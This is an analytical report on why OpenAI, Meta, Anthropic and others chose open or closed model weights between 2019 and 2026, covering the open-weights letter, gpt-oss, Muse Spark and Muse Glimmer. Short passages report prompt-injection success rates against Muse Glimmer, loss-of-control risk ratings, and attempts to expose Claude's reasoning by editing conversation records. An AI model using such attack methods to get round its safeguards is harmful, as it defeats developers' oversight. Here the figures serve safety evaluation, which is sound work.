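Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's anonymous sources said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the companies.

Masnick (2026) made a more specific complaint in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose full title adds that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Amodei had called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory testing. Even without a ban on open weights, each of these measures could slow the competitors that undercut Anthropic's prices.

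Amodei answered that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He conceded that banning Chinese models from American businesses would protect companies like his from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". He argued that such a ban would do little for safety because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said he had set out his concerns in an essay six months earlier, well before Kimi K3 appeared. He added that the danger from an authoritarian government's most powerful model does not depend on whether its weights are public.

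His opposition to a ban that would have helped Anthropic is some evidence in his favour, but not much if the company expected similar protection from other rules. The essay's date is also inconclusive, since Anthropic was already selling closed models when he wrote it.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's support for rules that would have imposed costs on it. Its June proposal tied penalties to a company's global revenue. Anthropic also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and public reports, and allowed the state attorney general to sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would be unlikely to choose the stricter version. But a rich company might accept costs that poorer rivals could not afford, which is what critics mean by regulatory capture. Anthropic's actions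 therefore fit a sincere concern about safety, a commercial strategy or both.

### Does revenue predict a company's position?

Axios suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The following table compares seven large American companies.

| Company | How it earns money from AI | Among the first 25 signers | Signed by August 3 | Listed as an Alliance member |
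|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud and business software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Little direct income from models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Cloud and chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Cloud and closed models | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Closed models | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Closed models | No | No | No |

How companies earn money predicts well which ones signed first. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell sell products that people need to run models, Hugging Face distributes models, and companies such as Replit and ServiceNow build products on them. Not all the signers were independent of each other, since Mistral and Black Forest Labs were developing models with Nvidia. None of the three companies best known for closed frontier models signed at first.

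By Monday, two of those three, Google and OpenAI, had signed, so revenue alone no longer predicted who would sign. Google's signature is less surprising because Google has a cloud business. OpenAI depends much more on selling access to closed models, and days earlier Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

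The companies may have changed their minds to protect their reputations. Masnick writes that their absence "quickly became the story" and led them to reconsider. The timing fits, and TechRadar reported in its headline that OpenAI signed "quietly", as a company might if it wanted to end criticism without drawing attention to its change of position. But large companies can also take a few days to approve a public statement, and OpenAI had already said that it supported openness in some form.

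OpenAI and Google may also have feared regulation, since they publish gpt-oss and Gemma and broad restrictions on open weights could have affected those products. Anthropic had released no open-weight model, so it had no comparable product to protect. Whether a company already had an open model therefore predicts these three decisions better than its main source of income does, though three companies are too few to prove a rule.

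Signing the letter also committed companies to very little. It did not oblige anyone to release a model, and it left room for legal action against unlawful distillation, which OpenAI wanted. In CSET's terms it was a weak signal, because a signer could keep its flagship models closed, as both companies did, without breaking its word.

Joining the Open Secure AI Alliance requires more of a company than signing the letter, because members are meant to share useful technology. Microsoft contributed a system for finding software flaws, and SpaceXAI published a coding agent and said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. The Alliance later grew to more than 120 members, still without those three, which may have preferred their own security programmes to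 one led by Nvidia. Still, companies' sources of revenue predict who joined the Alliance better than they predict who signed the letter, as one would expect if companies follow their financial interests more closely when a commitment requires more of them.

A company's position can also differ from its employees' views. Shortly before July 28, OpenAI signed a letter warning against premature restrictions. On July 28, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The two requests are compatible, but together they suggest that Anthropic's worries were more common than its decision not to sign the letter implied.

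### What the criticism cost Anthropic

Refusing to sign the letter was one reason Anthropic became isolated. Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* described strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners. The Pentagon had also blacklisted the company in February after a disagreement about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and export controls had taken two of its models offline for almost three weeks that summer.

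Customers seemed to care less. Axios reported that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models, which led most independent benchmarks. The company's $965 billion valuation was higher than OpenAI's, but it dated from May, two months before the letter, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic withstood the criticism.

More useful figures came in October, when Patience reported that Anthropic had shown investors revenue that was still growing fast, though more slowly than before. Critics of its position could have contributed to the slowdown, but so could cheaper competitors or the difficulty of sustaining very rapid growth as a company gets larger. Criticism evidently did not drive away enough customers to stop Anthropic's growth in the months after the letter. A smaller loss of sales, or a loss of goodwill among officials and open-source programmers, would not show up in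 these figures.

Companies in a weaker position might respond differently. Anthropic could tolerate being unpopular because many customers thought its models were the best available. A developer with an ordinary closed model would be more vulnerable because customers who disliked its stance could switch without losing much.

### From August to December

The signers feared a ban, but none had come by mid-October. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had not added the Chinese model developers to the Entity List over distillation or issued a broad new policy on distillation. Washington was relying on narrower measures, such as restrictions on what government agencies could buy, while trying to strengthen American open models. The letter may have helped prevent a ban, but Kratsios had defended open models the day it came out, and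 some officials had opposed a ban long before.

In October Anthropic also reported new industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, and stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in ways that could expose the model's reasoning. On November 19 a Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres took effect. Amodei had asked for action on both distillation and chips. He did not get mandatory testing, since the federal programme set up in June was voluntary.

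The House committees published their report the day after the chip rule took effect. They found that American companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance. Their recommendations included building such an alternative, tracking where Chinese models were in use and punishing illicit distillation. The committees agreed with Nvidia and Microsoft at least on the need for American open models.

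The new measures had begun to affect Chinese developers by late November. People familiar with the companies' plans told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing, smaller model, on November 23.

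A worse chip shortage could both encourage and discourage open release. Moonshot could serve fewer customers itself, so it would have more reason to let other companies host its models. But it would also have fewer new models to release, and it might try to earn more from each one by tightening its licences.

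## OpenAI's return to open weights under criticism

OpenAI is a good test of whether criticism can push a closed developer to publish weights. Its name invites criticism for being closed, and it went almost six years without releasing an open-weight language model. A lawsuit has also revealed some of its leaders' private messages about open models, which we can compare with the reasons the company gave in public.

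### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, it originally favoured open-source development because it thought AI would be safer and more useful if outsiders could inspect and improve it.

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write a page or more of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the training data and code. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped the delay would give them time to discuss when such work should be public.

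Larger versions followed in May and August, and OpenAI published the full model on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then, OpenAI had evidence that releasing the full model would add little risk. People in a survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

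Some researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. Lowe (2019) set out their reasoning in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Newspapers are more likely to cover a dangerous AI than an ordinary one, OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, and a nonprofit can turn publicity into donations. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, believed that the company's concern was sincere but conceded that outsiders had to take its word for it. The EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

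The full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 did not settle whether OpenAI had first withheld the weights out of caution or for publicity. A cautious developer would have published them after watching for misuse, but a developer that wanted publicity could have done the same, since it would already have had the attention in February. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it gave up little by withholding the weights. By Spence's reasoning, the decision was therefore a poor signal of how much the company cared about safety.

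### Closed models and the company's name

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and the company could cut off users who misused the model. Only the first reason was commercial, but from then on OpenAI earned money by keeping its language models closed, which made its safety arguments harder to judge. It still published the weights of some other models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

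OpenAI's leaders privately discussed releasing an open language model long before DeepSeek became famous. Willison (2026) quotes an email, made public through Musk's lawsuit, that Altman sent to the board on October 1, 2022. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI (which made the open image generator Stable Diffusion) or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

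His colleagues had similar thoughts. In 2022 text messages included in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible and set standards for developers, which she thought would also reduce competition. She objected to rushing out a model just because Stability might release one.

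These messages show that OpenAI considered giving a model away to hurt its rivals, a motive it did not mention in public. It would have lost little by doing so, since it already had GPT-4, a much better model that it had shown to its board that summer. Yet it never released the model Altman proposed, so this motive was not enough by itself.

Criticism grew when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its weights, its size or how it was trained. OpenAI cited competition and safety in the technical report. Elon Musk, who had co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, had complained a month earlier that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company". Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, collected other complaints. Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute did not mind the secrecy but thought the company should rename itself "ClosedAI".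 Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who would rather work on open models. Lerner and Tirole's theory predicts this kind of recruiting advantage, though it is unclear whether anyone accepted the offer.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the change by saying of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become so powerful that publishing it would be unwise, but he admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that current models were not all that capable, though OpenAI was already keeping them closed. By his account, therefore, commercial interest explains the secrecy around GPT-4 better than safety does.

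Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of breaking a founding agreement to develop open-source AI and of keeping GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, The Decoder reported. OpenAI responded by publishing old emails, including one in which Musk urged it to announce $1 billion in funding, far more than Altman had planned, according to Fortune (2024). In 2026 a jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* notes that neither the judge nor the jury ruled on the substance of his claims.

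OpenAI knew that open weights could improve a developer's reputation. In a March 2024 comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) listed "brand, recruiting, and attracting a developer ecosystem" among other companies' reasons for publishing them. It also defended its own approach, saying that it and Microsoft could stop state-backed hackers from using GPT-4 because the model was closed.

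### Altman's remark and the road to gpt-oss

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He said that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that some of his colleagues disagreed and this was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session, he called R1 "a very good model" and predicted that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

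This remark is the best evidence that criticism influenced OpenAI, because Altman accepted the critics' main point. But the remark did not commit the company to anything, and he made it just after a rival had won worldwide praise for an open model.

On March 31, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model within months. He said the company had been considering this for a long time but had put other priorities first, according to Learn Prompting's *OpenAI to Release 'Very, Very Good' Open-Weight Language Model* (2025). OpenAI raised $40 billion the same day, at a valuation of $300 billion, so R1 had not caused investors to lose interest in the company.

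OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman said it would come later in the summer and hinted that something unexpected had caused the delay, as PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist* reported. In July, he postponed it indefinitely, saying the company needed to run more safety tests.

Some commenters in the Hacker News thread *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (martinald, 2025) doubted that safety testing was the real reason for the delay. One noted that Moonshot had released its impressive Kimi K2 the same day and suggested that OpenAI now had to aim higher. Another called safety tests for language models a marketing scheme. The second delay lasted about three and a half weeks, which would have been enough time to run more tests or to improve the model. OpenAI later published detailed test results and described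 changes it had made on the advice of outside experts, so the tests were real, but it is unknown whether they were the only reason for the delay.

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had first fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking and found that the model stayed below the company's threshold for "high" capability. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) said the models would let people run and customise AI on their own computers, help small organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed models, and support safety research. The company also wanted to spread "democratic AI rails", meaning American technology that others could build on.

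### Weighing the explanations

We can rule out some causes of the March 2025 announcement, and weaken the case for others, by comparing the dates.

| Event | Date | Timing relative to the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's email proposing an open model | October 2022 | 2½ years before |
| Criticism of GPT-4's secrecy | March 2023 | 2 years before |
| Musk's first lawsuit | February 2024 | 13 months before |
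| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 10 weeks before |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Days after |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | 16 weeks after |

Critics had attacked OpenAI's secrecy for years without getting an open language model, so criticism alone does not explain why the company changed course in 2025, though it may have contributed. In February 2023, Altman told Musk in an email that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, which suggests that at least one decision-maker took them personally. Criticism may also have become harder to ignore after DeepSeek published R1, a strong model, because OpenAI could no longer easily argue that good AI required secrecy. But R1 caused ordinary commercial worry as well as embarrassment, so the timing does not show which of them influenced OpenAI.

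Competition from Chinese developers is the explanation that best fits the timing of OpenAI's return to open weights. But when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it declined to compare the models with DeepSeek's or Qwen's (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). A company trying to prove that it had caught up with Chinese developers might be expected to publish that comparison, unless the results were unflattering. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025), Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks said he did not see the announcement as mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI also wanted to take influence from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Altman encouraged this reading by promising not to do anything "silly" like Meta, whose licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

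Chinese models may have given OpenAI a reason to release an open model, and they also made the release easier to defend on safety grounds. The company argued that gpt-oss would add little to the dangerous capabilities of open models because Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were already about as capable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. Kimi K2 came out only in July, so this argument was stronger in August than it would have been in June.

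Some customers also needed models they could run themselves. Rao mentioned companies that want to keep their data in-house and manufacturers that want to put AI in machines without an internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, said that without an open model, OpenAI could not offer such customers a complete service and might have had to use another company's model. In March, Altman had mentioned companies and governments that "prefer to run a model themselves", as quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI To Launch Next Powerful Open-Weight Language Model Since GPT-2*. OpenAI had also tested gpt-oss with the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake before the release.

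This demand was real but not new. Companies had been running Llama on their own computers since 2023. The demand explains why an open model was useful to OpenAI, but it explains less well why the company waited until 2025. OpenAI did not sell access to gpt-oss through its own API at launch, so it was not counting on income from hosting. It recommended its closed models to developers who wanted built-in tools or models that could handle images. Gpt-oss could therefore attract customers to OpenAI's paid products, as Google's Gemma can attract them to Gemini.

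American policy is a weaker explanation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 encouraged open-weight models, but OpenAI had announced its plans almost four months earlier. The company may have seen the policy coming. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, made a patriotic case for the plans, writing that America needed both open and closed models to prevail over Chinese AI. He said that open models would spread democratic principles and that closed ones would protect America's advantage and prevent misuse. Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides".

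Finally, gpt-oss cost OpenAI little in lost sales. The larger model was roughly as good as o4-mini on core reasoning tests and generally behind o3, and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. According to Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company deliberately designed the model using only publicly known components, so it gave away no secrets. The release fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction about weaker models. But OpenAI had had models weaker than its best for years and could have opened one at any time, so the low cost explains its choice of model but not the timing of the release.

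The evidence suggests that OpenAI had wanted an open model since at least 2022, that R1 made releasing one urgent, and that the company chose a model it could give away without losing much. Criticism probably strengthened the case for release within the company, but no published document shows that this was the deciding factor.

### No successor by December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss in the sixteen months that followed. Users were asking for one by spring 2026. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a post on the company's forum, one user proposed a 48-billion-parameter model that would support 96 languages. The language models OpenAI announced that autumn, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, were all closed.

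In August 2026, OpenAI was still using its older model gpt-oss-120b, this time to measure the speed of its new Jalapeño chip (OpenAI, *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). An open model suits this purpose because other chipmakers can run it too and compare their results.

The lack of a successor is a clue to why OpenAI released gpt-oss. If OpenAI mainly wanted to serve customers who run models on their own computers, it would have a reason to keep the model up to date, as Google has done with Gemma, whereas one release might be enough to answer critics or respond to DeepSeek. However, OpenAI may have found that too few customers wanted the model, or that a stronger one would be too dangerous to publish. In its 2024 comment, it had warned that if a future model posed severe risks, society might have to strengthen its defences before the weights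 could be released safely, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI's own safety rules could therefore make another open release harder as its models improve, even if it still wants one.

### Dean Ball and Kimi K3

Criticism of OpenAI's attitude to openness returned in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who had helped design the Trump administration's AI strategy before joining OpenAI, warned of "full AI communism" in a post on July 17. He acknowledged there that K3 seemed to be a very good model but described the future he feared as "a dystopian hellscape", Scientific American reported.

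Ball's argument was partly economic. Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, summarises it as a claim that open weights slow AI development. Developers spend heavily on computing because they expect to charge for the best models. If anyone can host a model that is almost as good, prices fall and developers have less money to develop the next one. This is plausible, but the effect could be smaller than Ball feared if cheaper AI increases demand, as it did after R1.

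Ball's employer attracted as much attention as his argument. Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days* observed that many people disliked the post, particularly because it came from someone at OpenAI. The company's name made him easier to criticize. Lowe had noticed a similar effect in 2019, when the word "Open" made some researchers angrier about GPT-2. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Ball personally supported open models but now worked for OpenAI.

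Some readers also thought Ball wanted the government to restrict Chinese models. it-daily's *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3* presented the post that way, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, rejected the idea. Ball denied that he was demanding restrictions and said he was predicting what the government would do. That distinction was easy to miss because Ball worked for OpenAI, which might benefit from the restrictions.

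OpenAI then signed the July letter supporting open weights, after rumours that it would not (Latent Space, 2026). Criticism may have prompted the signature, but by December OpenAI had not released a new open-weight language model.

Magdy and other critics had complained in 2023 that OpenAI's secrecy did not match its name. Gpt-oss did not end that criticism and could not fully answer it, because the company did not publish the models' training data or the details of how it trained them. OpenAI also kept its best models closed, so critics could repeat the complaint with each new one. Gpt-oss-120b still remained popular for at least six months after its release, judging by Lambert and Brand's download figures, so people evidently found it useful whether or not they thought OpenAI deserved its name.

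Researchers do not seem to have measured whether the criticism became less common or less harsh after August 2025. Stanford computer scientist James Landay expects Chinese developers and smaller American ones to push leading companies to open more capable models. If OpenAI responds with a stronger open model, comparing that release with gpt-oss could help show whether rivals or critics have more influence. A release soon after a rival's success would point to competition, while one that followed a wave of criticism without any new rival would be much better evidence that reputation matters.

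## Meta's changes of course between open and closed models

Meta has changed direction twice, whereas OpenAI has returned to open weights only once. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, kept its new Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, and returned to open weights that August. A good explanation of Meta's motives has to fit all three decisions, and several explanations that sound convincing for one decision fail for another.

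### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in favour of open-source AI, by which he meant models like Llama. He wrote that because Meta did not sell access to its models, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed developers. He did not want Meta's products to depend on platforms that rivals controlled. He also hoped that open models, with Llama in the lead, would become the industry standard.

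These commercial reasons could all stop applying. If Meta began selling access to its models, giving them away would reduce its sales, and if Llama fell behind, it could hardly set a standard. Zuckerberg also said on a podcast that year that open release might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

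In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. That argument applies just as well to a company that sells models, so if it had been his main reason, a change in Meta's business should not have affected his decision.

### From Llama 4 to a closed Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed many people. Critics alleged that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*, and the models fell well behind those of rivals. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, was "coming into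 sight" (Fortune, 2025).

A month later he published an essay on "personal superintelligence". He still wanted to share AI's benefits widely, but he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

Zuckerberg had mentioned this safety condition a year earlier, so he did not invent it as an excuse after Llama 4. But Meta's models had become less competitive, not suddenly dangerous, and Meta was now paying heavily for researchers whose work an open release would partly reveal to rivals. In the essay, Zuckerberg prepared the public for closed models before Meta had one that was too powerful to release.

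Muse Spark, the new team's first model, came out in April 2026. It was free in Meta's apps, and a few partners could try it through an API, but Meta did not publish its weights, size, architecture or training data. It came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 52, compared with 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI, and was weaker at coding.

Lerner and Tirole's theory suggests that a company in this position should be tempted to open its model, since it has few sales to lose, but Meta kept its model closed. One explanation is that Meta wanted to compete for business customers, and *Life After Llama* interprets the API as a sign of this. Zuckerberg's first reason for openness in 2024 was therefore already weakening.

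The change worried developers who had built products on Llama, but no one appears to have measured how many stopped using Meta's models because of it. Meta had less goodwill to lose than in 2024, since Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Axios had also reported in April that Meta still intended to open some models later.

### Wang's safety explanation

In May 2026, Wang said that safety checks had made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. This seems hard to reconcile with the Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report. Meta's summary of that report, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), says that the company's tests showed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" and that the model was not capable enough to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

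A model can be safe enough to run on its developer's servers but too dangerous to release openly. Meta tested Muse Spark before and after adding protections. These included filters and live monitoring, which downloaded copies would lack. If a model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lets the company deploy it only with working safeguards. This rule could permit a closed release but prevent an open one if the safeguards run on Meta's servers.

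The framework covers three catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI. The possible ratings for each are "critical", "high" and "moderate or lower". Meta later disclosed that the first version of Muse Spark had received the lowest rating for cyberattacks and loss of control. If Wang was referring to risks in the framework, the most likely obstacle was therefore the risk from chemical and biological weapons. He may also have meant harms that Meta handles under other policies, such as threats to children.

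Wang's explanation is plausible, but he gave it only after developers had begun to complain. In its April summary, Meta said it applied the same standards to open and closed models, but gave no safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. A company that wanted to sell access to its model would also find it less embarrassing to cite safety than to admit that its business had changed.

### The return to open weights in August 2026

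Meta was one of the first companies to sign the July 24 letter defending open weights. Four days later, the Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. But on August 5, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model. Customers could get a discount on its API by letting Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers.

On August 10, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone". The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

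Meta had evidently been planning some kind of return to open models, though it may have decided late about Muse Spark 1.2. It must have started work on Muse Glimmer well before August 5, because it had to train the model on Muse Spark's outputs, compress it to fit on a home computer, and get outside software to support it. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, argues instead that a company that changes its strategy in five days is probably responding to something. Zuckerberg's explanation, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, was that Meta could resume open releases now that its new AI lab was up and running.

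In the essay, Zuckerberg argued that AI would be most dangerous if a single company or government controlled it. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". A year earlier, he had presented the dangers of superintelligence as a reason to limit openness, but he now presented openness as a protection against centralisation.

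Much of the essay was about government policy. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted the US government to make it easier for American developers to compete with them, including by loosening limits on training data. He warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign rivals. He proposed that leading developers share partly trained models and technical staff with the government, instead of a fixed review period before release. He also defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe."

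Meta would benefit from most of these policies. For example, it had just used distillation to make Muse Glimmer. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter.

Patience notes that Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving away a small model costs it little revenue. People who run the model on their own computers also save Meta the cost of serving them. This mattered more in 2026, when Meta planned to invest at least $130 billion and its free cash flow had fallen 91% in a year. The main drawback of openness is that Meta cannot learn from how people use downloaded copies.

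Patience's analysis also supports Zuckerberg's old concern about depending on rivals. An always-on AI assistant needs access to a person's files, calendar and screen, which Apple and Google give their own software but often refuse to others. With open weights, Meta can get its models onto personal computers where such access is easier to obtain.

After the announcement, Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has long attacked Meta's use of personal data, said that "unfortunately" it had to agree with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, but it called his essay self-serving and said it did not share his vision of the future. A supporter of open-source AI quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) warned that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta. People can evidently admire a company's open releases without trusting the company more.

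### The board's new role

Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether Meta followed them. Under the framework Meta had published in April, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approved releases, and the board had only general oversight.

Patience sees this as a real concession from a company that its founder controls. He thinks Meta also wanted to reassure business customers, who had seen it change its licensing approach twice in six months and could not be sure later models would be open.

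But the directors' new power would only partly reassure those customers. It covers only safety, so the board might stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model but could not make the company publish a safe one that it would rather sell. The power would first be seriously tested if Zuckerberg wanted to release a model that the directors thought unsafe.

### Muse Glimmer's safety ratings

Meta based its safety ratings for Muse Glimmer partly on the model being weaker than Muse Spark. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, says that this puts Glimmer outside the definition of frontier AI in the company's framework. Meta rated it anyway, as "moderate or lower" for all three catastrophic risks. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings and was "broadly" more capable.

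This is a reasonable shortcut if dangerous abilities rise and fall with general ability, but a model can be weaker overall and still be good at a particular task. Meta designed Glimmer to carry out long tasks with software tools, a skill that is also useful for hacking. Meta reported that Glimmer solved 51.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test. Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 solved 36.9%. Hacking tests on Glimmer itself, including a version fine-tuned for hacking, would have been better evidence.

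Meta ran separate tests of Glimmer's chemical and biological knowledge. Glimmer scored below Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 on all six tests in the model card, although the gaps varied widely.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (chemistry) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| WMDP (biology) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% |

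Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible, because anyone who wanted help from an open model could already download a more capable one, such as Kimi K3. This argument from marginal risk is stronger than the inference about hacking because Meta measured Glimmer directly. But it assumes that Kimi K3 was safe enough to release, or at least that its release cannot be undone.

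Meta tested how Glimmer handled ordinary harmful requests with software filtering its inputs and outputs, and it recommends that downstream developers add such protections. Meta also published some results in which its model did not rank first. In tests of attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

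### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark's weights on October 15, 2026, 66 days after promising to do so, and announced the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The released version was 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Articles from August 2026 describe the release as a promise, so they can give the impression that the model was still closed at the end of the year.

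Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 by then, and some people suspected that Muse Spark Open was a version of it damaged by safety training. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it was much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only one point. Meta said the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when people ran it without outside filters.

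Meta also said that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card but had not yet published the full evaluation report. Its April framework calls for an updated report when a closed model becomes open, because people can then do more with it. Meta's announcement did not mention worst-case fine-tuning.

Meta gave Glimmer the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but put many more conditions on Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, high-revenue companies need a separate licence, and all companies that use the model in products must display "Built with Muse" and follow Meta's acceptable use rules. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use them to train other models. This seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's principle that people can learn from anything they can observe.

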